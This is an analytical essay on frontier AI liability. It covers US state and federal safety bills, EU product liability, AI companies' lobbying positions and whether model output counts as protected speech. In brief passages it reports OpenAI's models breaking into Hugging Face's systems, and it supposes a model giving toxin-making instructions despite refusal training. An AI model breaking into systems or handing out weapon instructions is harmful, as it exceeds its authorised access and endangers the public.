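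As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 and contains no audit requirement. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* instead gives July 1, 2027 as the starting date and lists audits among the duties.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on July 7, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework and audit requirements until January 1, 2028.

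| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
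| Protection from claims over harm | None | None | None |

The Illinois audit is the biggest addition. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the law's requirements. This partly answers the complaint that nobody systematically checks whether developers keep their commitments.

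However, the audit checks compliance, so an auditor could correctly find that a developer had followed a framework too weak to protect anybody. The audit may still help the town, because the developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, and a plaintiff's lawyers would certainly ask for it.

New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, such as the person who made a toxin, was responsible for the harm. This clause adds little protection, because defendants can generally make that argument already. New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 both preserve existing remedies in almost the same words as California's law. SB 315 therefore has none of the immunity in SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported.

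### What compliance is worth in court

If the townspeople sue for negligence, the developer could be held liable even if it followed its framework exactly. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more. This doctrine is well settled in both negligence and product liability cases.

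Courts have yet to settle how much weight to give evidence that a developer followed its own AI framework. Unlike a driver who keeps to a speed limit set by the government, the developer is following rules it wrote itself, and the plaintiff's lawyers would point this out to the jury.

The developer might also argue that it did what other AI companies do. Courts accept industry custom as evidence, but it isn't conclusive. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm. Radios weren't yet standard on tugs, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

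Frontier AI laws make industry custom easier to prove because they force companies to publish what they do. If four of the five largest developers promised a tested biology filter and the fifth released its model without one, a plaintiff suing the fifth would have a strong argument. If none of them promised a filter, the defendant could use that in its favour, but it might still lose because, under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find an entire industry's custom negligent. It is uncertain whether a handful of companies writing fairly different documents have a custom at all.

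Now suppose the developer published a promise to install the filter and broke it. The townspeople could use the broken promise in several ways, some much better established than others.

They could argue that the developer violated a safety statute, since SB 53 requires it to comply with its framework. In California, an unexcused violation can create a presumption of negligence if the legislature meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. New York courts often treat the violation of a statute as negligence in itself, while Illinois courts treat it as strong but rebuttable evidence. This long-standing doctrine is untested in this context. The argument is helped by the fact that the town's injuries are the kind SB 53 addresses. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law and that the legislature never chose the filter as a standard.

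New York and Illinois also state that their laws create no private right of action, so private parties cannot sue over the violation itself. But the townspeople would be suing for ordinary negligence and using the violation as evidence, and the clauses preserving existing remedies support them. A developer could still argue that the legislature wanted only the Attorney General to act on violations.

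It is safer to offer the framework only as the company's own safety rule. Courts commonly let juries see a defendant's internal rules, but many refuse to treat them as the legal standard, because that would punish companies for setting rules stricter than the law requires. Suppose reasonable care required a filter that blocked 95% of dangerous requests, and the developer promised 99% in its framework but achieved 97%. The developer would have broken its framework and could face a fine, but it wouldn't necessarily have been negligent.

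The hardest argument to win is that the promise created a duty to the town. Tort law sometimes holds people responsible for safety tasks they volunteer to perform. A plaintiff usually has to show that they or someone else relied on the promise, or that careless performance made the danger worse. A hospital that chose the model because of its published framework might be able to show reliance. People who had never heard of the framework would struggle to make their case, and courts haven't established how the doctrine applies to AI safety commitments.

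Complying with SB 53 therefore gives a careful developer some help in court, which slightly supports the shield claim. But a developer that breaks its promises may end up worse off.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects from workforce policy to frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. On July 23 the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill developed from the draft.

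The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go well beyond state laws. Companies would still write their own frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for them. The basic fine would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that left out a promised $30 million filter for a year could face $365 million in fines, so breaking the promise would cost more than keeping it if the government enforced the law. A loss of control would also count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, unlike in California.

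The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough. A model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. This resembles the cost-benefit reasoning behind negligence law, but the verifier would apply it before any harm occurred.

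Verifiers would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to their recommendations. The bill doesn't directly fine a developer for rejecting a recommendation, though the Under Secretary could write rules that require corrective action. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

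The bill's liability shield protects the verifiers. If a verifier carelessly approved a useless filter, the townspeople couldn't recover damages from it. They could recover only for death or serious physical injury, and only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal statute that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The immunity may persuade cautious firms to become verifiers, because liability for a single catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt them. But it also removes a reason to be careful, and leaves the possible loss of a licence as the main financial threat.

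Developers get no equivalent immunity in the sections on audits and verification. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which covers the July bill, describes none elsewhere. According to the summary, states couldn't impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of this kind of law. Generally applicable laws, such as negligence law, would remain in force.

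The town's claim against the developer would therefore probably survive. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for approved medical devices also blocked many injury lawsuits, because a verdict can in effect require a safer design. The developer could make the same argument about the word "obligations". The clause protecting generally applicable laws makes that argument harder to win, and a sentence expressly preserving common-law claims would make it harder still. The town might lose some useful evidence if state frameworks and audits disappeared, although the federal versions would largely replace them.

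On November 19, Trahan released a new summary of the bill, which had changed to floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Her office had not published the full text by November 29, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that somebody would still have to decide which laws are more protective. Illinois's audits, for example, might count as weaker than federal verification or as an additional protection. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator was still criticising a three-year preemption clause at a panel on December 1. The July summary, however, mentions no time limit.

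The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The Senate's duty-of-care draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft in March 2026 that would give AI developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would also let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs sue over defective design and failures to warn. According to her office's outline, the draft would override state laws on managing catastrophic risk but keep generally applicable law, including the common law.

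This would add to developers' liability. SB 53 could lose its force while injured people gained a federal claim. However, the townspeople never used the model, so a duty owed to users might not help them. They would probably have to rely on the product liability provisions or state negligence law.

### How Europe separates compliance from compensation

The European Union's AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

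A developer can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, and rely on it to show that it complies until formal European standards replace it. A developer that doesn't must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signatories must also write safety frameworks. But because the Act separately requires mitigation, a developer could follow a weak framework exactly and still break European law. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million.

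Following the code helps a company with its regulator but doesn't make it immune to claims by people it injures. Those claims fall under national law and, from December 9, 2026, the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own law. The directive expressly covers software, including AI. Under it, injured people must prove that a product was defective and caused their harm, but not that its maker was careless.

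Under the directive, if a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to rebut this. Courts also consider safety requirements more generally when they decide whether a product was defective, but a company that met them all can still lose. Compliance is a complete defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, for example if a regulation forced the company to use the faulty component.

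It isn't yet clear whether courts will treat the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models as product safety requirements of this kind. The code is voluntary, so departing from it shouldn't automatically trigger the presumption, though it might help prove the developer broke the Act.

If the poisoned town were in Europe rather than California, its victims would have some advantages. A court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and would presume a defect if the developer refused. If technical complexity made the case excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume a defect or a causal link that the victims had shown to be likely. The poisoner's contribution to the harm also wouldn't reduce what the developer owed.

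The townspeople would still have to persuade the court that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and the developer would reply that no general-purpose model can stop every determined criminal. The developer could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may restrict that defence. Models on the market before December 9 remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. Developers replace their models often, so the new rules should cover most models in use fairly soon.

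## Company statements and lobbying: what AI companies have asked lawmakers for

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't protect developers from lawsuits, but companies may have asked for more than they got. Their letters, testimony and draft bills are a fairly good record of what they wanted. In 2024, most of them opposed a bill that would have increased their liability. This is a problem for the shield claim, which holds that companies back safety laws to limit their liability.

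### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, relied much more heavily on liability than SB 53 does. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have looked at the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar companies. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with an excellent plan could still have lost in court.

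If a violation hurt somebody or created an imminent danger, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The Attorney General could also have sued for damages, and the bill would not have changed anyone else's existing rights to sue. It would also have voided contracts that shifted developers' liability onto customers and let courts look past subsidiaries set up to avoid liability.

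Meta complained in a letter, GovTech reported, of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might be held liable for what others did with their technology. This was a serious worry for Meta because it let other companies download and adapt its Llama models. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at a group sponsoring the bill, replied that a company imposing such a severe risk on the public without good justification should be ready to take responsibility. A coalition of trade groups led by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, made much the same complaint as Meta.

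Google also publicly opposed the bill, according to The Nation (2024). Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, all critics of the bill, had registered lobbyists working on it. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it favoured federal regulation. Wiener answered that the company hadn't criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI's letter is therefore weak evidence about whether liability was its reason for opposing the bill.

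Anthropic wanted to keep liability but drop much of the regulation. In July, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would support the bill if they dropped a proposed new agency and most enforcement before harm occurred. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so the developer has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

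A company seeking protection from liability would probably not have volunteered this argument, since lawyers for the poisoned town could quote it in court. In the same letter, Anthropic rejected the sufficiency claim, writing that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. Its proposal did suit the company in some ways. The proposal would have avoided agency-written rules, and Anthropic could expect to do well when courts compared safety plans because it had published the industry's first plan of this kind.

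Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* described one of them as allowing the Attorney General to sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. This slightly overstates the change, because the final bill limited the large penalties in that way but still let the Attorney General ask a court to stop any violation. Anthropic (2024) raised this as a concern in its August letter to Newsom but concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

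Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the most expensive models, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. These objections had little to do with liability, and he still wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprinted the message.

SB 53 replaced the duty of care with transparency requirements, and legislators weakened it further to satisfy opponents. According to the committee, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the registered supporters. The registered opponents were all trade associations, although OpenAI also lobbied against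 the bill.

### Anthropic's requests after the veto

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after the last of those amendments. Its two main reasons were that the bill would turn practices leading companies already followed into legal duties and that it would create a level playing field. Without the bill, Anthropic argued, developers might feel growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. This economic argument for binding rivals makes sense even if the law has no effect on lawsuits.

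Anthropic had little to lose by endorsing SB 53, because it was already doing most of what the bill required. The endorsement is also hard to reconcile with its letter to Newsom a year earlier, in which it warned that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It called "harder incentives" essential and suggested stronger liability as one of them. SB 53 includes fines, but they depend mostly on what a company chooses to promise. Anthropic may have accepted the best bill that California was likely to pass after a veto. A sceptic could argue that it lost interest in liability once a less demanding law was available.

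Anthropic's actions in 2026 make the sceptic's answer less convincing. In June, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) asked governments to make the largest developers test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire independent evaluators. The rules would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Fines would increase with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue.

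Anthropic also wrote that complying with a federal regime shouldn't itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. This rules out even a rebuttable presumption, the weakest of the usual protections. Anthropic argued that Congress should preempt state laws only if the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in the framework, and that even then Congress should not preempt injured people's claims.

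A policy paper commits a company to very little, so Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, is better evidence of what the company wants from lawmakers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes rules much like the framework's, with safety plans, public reports on new models and outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours.

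The draft would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion of damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency allowed to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

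These limits would give Anthropic real protection against the US government, which in 2026 issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This fits the blogger Zvi's view that the company feared a hostile administration more than lawsuits from injured people. The law firm's summary describes nothing that would stop the townspeople from suing, which is consistent with Anthropic's own account of the draft.

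The preemption clause is harder to defend, because Anthropic seems to have offered Congress preemption in return for less than it had said Congress should require. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic's options for federal enforcement included banning a developer from releasing further models until it corrected violations such as a missing or inadequate evaluation. The blocking power Baker Botts describes doesn't go that far. The draft wasn't a complete reversal, though, since the framework did list court enforcement as one way to prevent overreach.

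### OpenAI asks to choose its regulator

OpenAI's requests in 2025 were mostly about which government's rules AI companies would have to follow. In March it asked the White House to give companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government relief from state AI rules. In August its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

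These routes would have required very different things of a developer. The EU code falls under a law that requires companies to reduce serious risks. OpenAI's federal commitment was to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, to evaluate its models' national security capabilities. A company can let an agency test a model without promising to fix what the agency finds. Under Lehane's proposal, a developer could apparently have signed such an agreement and ignored California's own requirements.

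Lehane argued that federal and international bodies can run tests a state can't, including ones that need sensitive information. He was probably right, but that is a reason for California to use federal test results, not to give up its own rules. SB 53, as passed, accepts federal rules in place of its own only for incident reporting.

Lehane mentioned liability once, as something that might drive startups out of California. He didn't ask for protection from legal claims by people injured by OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2025) added in a post the next day that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

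### The Illinois shield bill

Six months later, on February 4, 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, which offered the same two routes to a much bigger benefit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

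If the poisoner's toxin had seriously injured 99 people in the town and done little damage to property, all of them could have sued the developer for negligence. If it had seriously injured 100, and the developer had met the bill's other conditions, none of them could have won without showing that the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill's shield would therefore have covered the largest disasters, for which liability is already weakest.

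The other conditions were easy to meet. The developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. A developer that promised a biology filter and released the model without one would have lost its protection. But the condition ended at release, so a developer that switched the filter off a week later might have kept its protection, unless a court considered that reckless. The bill didn't require an audit or set any minimum for what the protocol had to achieve. It also waived the requirement to publish either document if the developer foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

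A developer with a similar protocol could instead have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement would have had to give the agency access to the company's models and let it publish information about its evaluations of released models, but the models wouldn't have had to pass them. The bill's resemblance to Lehane's letter helps explain why OpenAI liked it, but doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the bill, because his proposal was public.

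Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's Global Affairs team, testified in favour of SB 3444. According to PPC Land (2026), she warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements and argued that state laws could be useful if they moved towards a federal system. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this". Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency laws shouldn't be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" was an exaggeration, since the bill didn't protect reckless developers or cover smaller disasters. Anthropic was nevertheless arguing against immunity that it would have received along with OpenAI.

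Opponents also cited a poll by the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had helped sponsor SB 53. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, said the group had asked people in Illinois "whether they think AI companies should be exempt from liability", and that 90% opposed it. PPC Land gives neither the exact wording nor the number of people polled, and Wisor's description of the question leaves out the bill's conditions. Most people would probably object to an unconditional exemption for any industry, so the poll is weak evidence of what they thought about this bill. Even so, Cunningham wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

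In May, Niedermeyer stated in new written testimony for OpenAI that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to a Transformer report reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 as a step towards common national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for an endorsement.

Her explanation doesn't fit the text of the bill very well. SB 3444 made publishing a condition for getting the shield, not a requirement for developers, and the only violation it created was lying in a certificate about a federal agreement. Without the shield, the bill contained almost nothing for OpenAI to support. The company had told reporters in April that it wanted penalties like those in California and New York, so it may have hoped that legislators would rewrite the bill. But a company seems unlikely to send somebody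 to testify for a six-page bill without noticing that it was mainly about immunity.

OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, a later version of Anthropic's preferred bill. This was a more meaningful change than disowning the shield, which was already unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no committee vote on the shield bill, which went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22. SB 315 contains no shield and requires the kind of audits that had been cut from New York's RAISE Act because of industry opposition. It became law in July.

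### Regulatory capture and the "moat"

By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require developers to strengthen their cybersecurity and to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. The company had lobbied against the same law a year earlier, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, and its models had since broken into Hugging Face.

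Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. He added that the rules might also be necessary. OpenAI reported that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Whatever its reasons for adopting safeguards, a company that has already paid for them gains when its rivals must pay too, so the request is consistent with both of Kimura's points.

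David Sacks made this charge more harshly, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in October 2025 that harming startups would make no sense for the company because they were among its most important customers. Anthropic had already praised SB 53's exemptions for startups and smaller companies when it endorsed the bill.

The argument over SB 53's revenue threshold mostly supports Amodei. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CalChamber and two technology trade groups objected to the bill's focus on companies with at least $500 million in revenue. They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build powerful and possibly risky models. They had a point about the risk, whatever their motives. But a company that wanted to use the law against startups would have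 had reason to join them, and Anthropic supported exempting companies below the threshold.

Sacks's charge is more plausible if the rivals are new laboratories with rich investors. Anthropic's 2026 framework would cover a developer with no revenue at all if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and trained a large enough model. This makes sense for safety, because such a company could build a model as dangerous as Anthropic's, but it could also be a serious competitor. Still, a $30 million filter would be at most 3% of its research budget, which isn't much of a barrier. The capture argument would be stronger against rules whose cost grew quickly, or that let a regulator delay a newcomer's release while older models stayed on sale.

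### Google, Meta and the White House Accord

Companies that resist legal mandates may still make voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

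Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. They have now agreed to hire auditors under an arrangement that a company can leave without breaking a statute. Meta clearly had other objections to SB 1047, and Google may have had some too, so this doesn't prove that they object to audits only when a law requires them. The timetable is also odd, since the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due.

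### What lobbying can reveal about motive

The reasons a company gives legislators may be true, but they will leave out less flattering motives, such as avoiding payments to poisoning victims or having a law to blame for refusing to answer questions about protein. People within a company can also support the same mandate for different reasons. An engineer might support it because it would make models safer, while a lawyer likes it because it makes the standard of care clearer.

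A company's motives are easier to judge from its positions on particular clauses. A company that wants equal rules should be willing to support a mandate that binds its competitors and doesn't limit lawsuits, while one that mainly wants protection from liability should lose interest when legislators remove that protection. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is therefore evidence that it wants equal rules, though it would be stronger evidence if it had come before the public criticism of SB 3444.

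Turning down liability protection that a company could have had for nothing is even better evidence. Anthropic did this in Illinois and, in its framework, at the federal level. It gave up fairly little in Illinois, because the shield was unlikely to pass and opposing it made a competitor look bad. It would be more impressive if Anthropic opposed a popular federal bill that combined a shield with other things the company wanted, such as limits on the government's power to suspend its models.

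A company seeking protection from liability would prefer vague duties and private reports, because detailed public records help plaintiffs. Anthropic's requests are mixed. It wants evaluators to see unredacted risk reports and be free to publish their disagreements with the company, which could be very useful to plaintiffs' lawyers. But it also wants incident reports to stay exempt from public records laws, as they are under SB 53. That exemption has a reasonable security justification, and it would also spare the company some embarrassment.

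A lawsuit by the town would be the hardest test of whether a developer only wanted equal rules. Such a developer could use its compliance as evidence that it had been careful, as any defendant would. If it argued instead that compliance with SB 53 or a federal law should end the case, it would be asking a judge for the protection from liability that legislators had refused to give it. That argument would be especially awkward for Anthropic, because the town could quote Anthropic's own framework in court.

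## Court rulings: is a company's control over model output protected speech?

If the poisoned town sued, the developer might have a constitutional defence. It could argue that a model's answers are speech, and that the First Amendment, which stops American governments from abridging free speech, also stops courts from awarding damages for them. It could make the same argument against a statute requiring it to block certain answers. People who think private editorial control is enough often rely on First Amendment law, but courts have decided much less about AI than either side tends to suggest.

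### From newspapers to news feeds

The doctrine began with newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, because deciding what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job. In *Hurley* (1995), the Court allowed the organisers of a Boston parade to exclude a gay group, even though they had let nearly everybody else march and had no single message of their own.

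Claims of editorial control don't always succeed in court. The Supreme Court accepted in 1994 that cable companies engage in speech when they choose which channels to carry, but in 1997 it upheld a law that made them carry local stations. In 2006 it ruled that the government could require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, reasoning that people would not mistake a recruiter's visit for a statement by the school.

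In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to social media. The case concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law barred them from removing posts because of the views expressed. Five justices said that a platform engages in its own expression when it ranks, labels and removes posts under its own standards, and that Texas could not override those choices to correct the mix of viewpoints.

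The Court sent both cases back, without striking down either law, because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, believes *Moody* protects AI companies, but concedes that the passage on curated feeds wasn't strictly necessary to the result. The justices wrote it to guide the lower courts. They didn't address feeds that respond only to what users do online, with no content standards, or decide how strict a test laws like these must pass.

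Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote the law firm Perkins Coie called decisive, questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. The privacy group EPIC counted four justices, including Barrett, who thought the answer might depend on how closely a machine's decisions reflect human ones (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*). The other three hadn't joined the majority's account of curated feeds, so a case about AI could divide the Court differently.

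### Is a guardrail an editorial choice?

Barthold bases his argument on the choices a developer makes when building a model. The developer selects the training text, and a model trained on slanted text tends to give slanted answers. The developer also decides which answers to reward and which requests the model should refuse. Barthold points to Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 produced images of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system. The episode shows that a developer can shape what its model produces, but the blame doesn't show that the output is the developer's speech, since people also blame carmakers for bad brakes.

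Daniel Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), thinks courts don't need to find a human speaker to protect AI output. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), he notes that courts protect video games, whose scenes depend on what the player does, as well as recipes and instruction manuals. Like Barthold, he also relies on the reader's right to receive information. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the Post Office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign publishers weren't suing. The free speech group FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that if AI output is unprotected, the government will have almost limitless power over what these systems may tell people.

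The reader's right to receive information is probably the best argument for protecting answers, but it doesn't help the reporter whose protein question Anthropic blocked. The First Amendment restrains governments, so the reporter could use it to challenge a law that banned biology answers, but not Anthropic's own filter.

Opponents of speech protection point out that nobody chose the particular words. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing the chatbot company Character.AI, described its output as "purely a process of statistical correlation" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The law professor Peter Salib has argued similarly, in the context of AI safety laws, that a developer who doesn't intend to communicate a particular output isn't speaking through it.

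Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock's paintings are protected even though he didn't know where each drop of paint would land. But Pollock could look at a canvas before showing it to anyone, whereas nobody at Anthropic reads an answer before the user gets it. Barthold's comparison with a library works better, because library staff can't know every opinion on the shelves.

The editorial argument seems stronger to me for refusals than for answers. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about toxins has decided what it doesn't want to convey. If the model still explains how to make a toxin, it is odd to call that explanation the developer's message, since the developer tried to prevent it.

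A separate objection to treating model output as protected speech is that some outputs carry out actions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but let the government restrict it because of what it did when somebody ran it. The distinction between what code expresses and what it does matters more with AI agents, because they operate computers. OpenAI would struggle to defend its model's break-in to Hugging Face's systems as an editorial choice.

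### The *Garcia* ruling

The first American court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech did not settle the question. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss it, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

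Conway relied on Barrett's question about human choice, although Barrett had asked it about machines that remove posts rather than write them. She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. She also let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

In *Garcia*, Conway declined to decide, before hearing any evidence, whether chatbot output is speech. Critics of AI companies sometimes cite the decision as a ruling that it isn't. The decision doesn't bind other judges, and Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal at that stage. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The settlement ended the prospect of an appeals court reviewing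 Conway's reasoning.

### Can a state forbid an answer?

If AI output is speech, a law that forbids some of it because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that it has a compelling reason and is using the least restrictive means. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, expects courts to strike down most such laws, including limits on messages about self-harm and requirements that chatbots be politically neutral. Barthold expects the same of most bans on AI companions for minors and on AI-generated professional advice.

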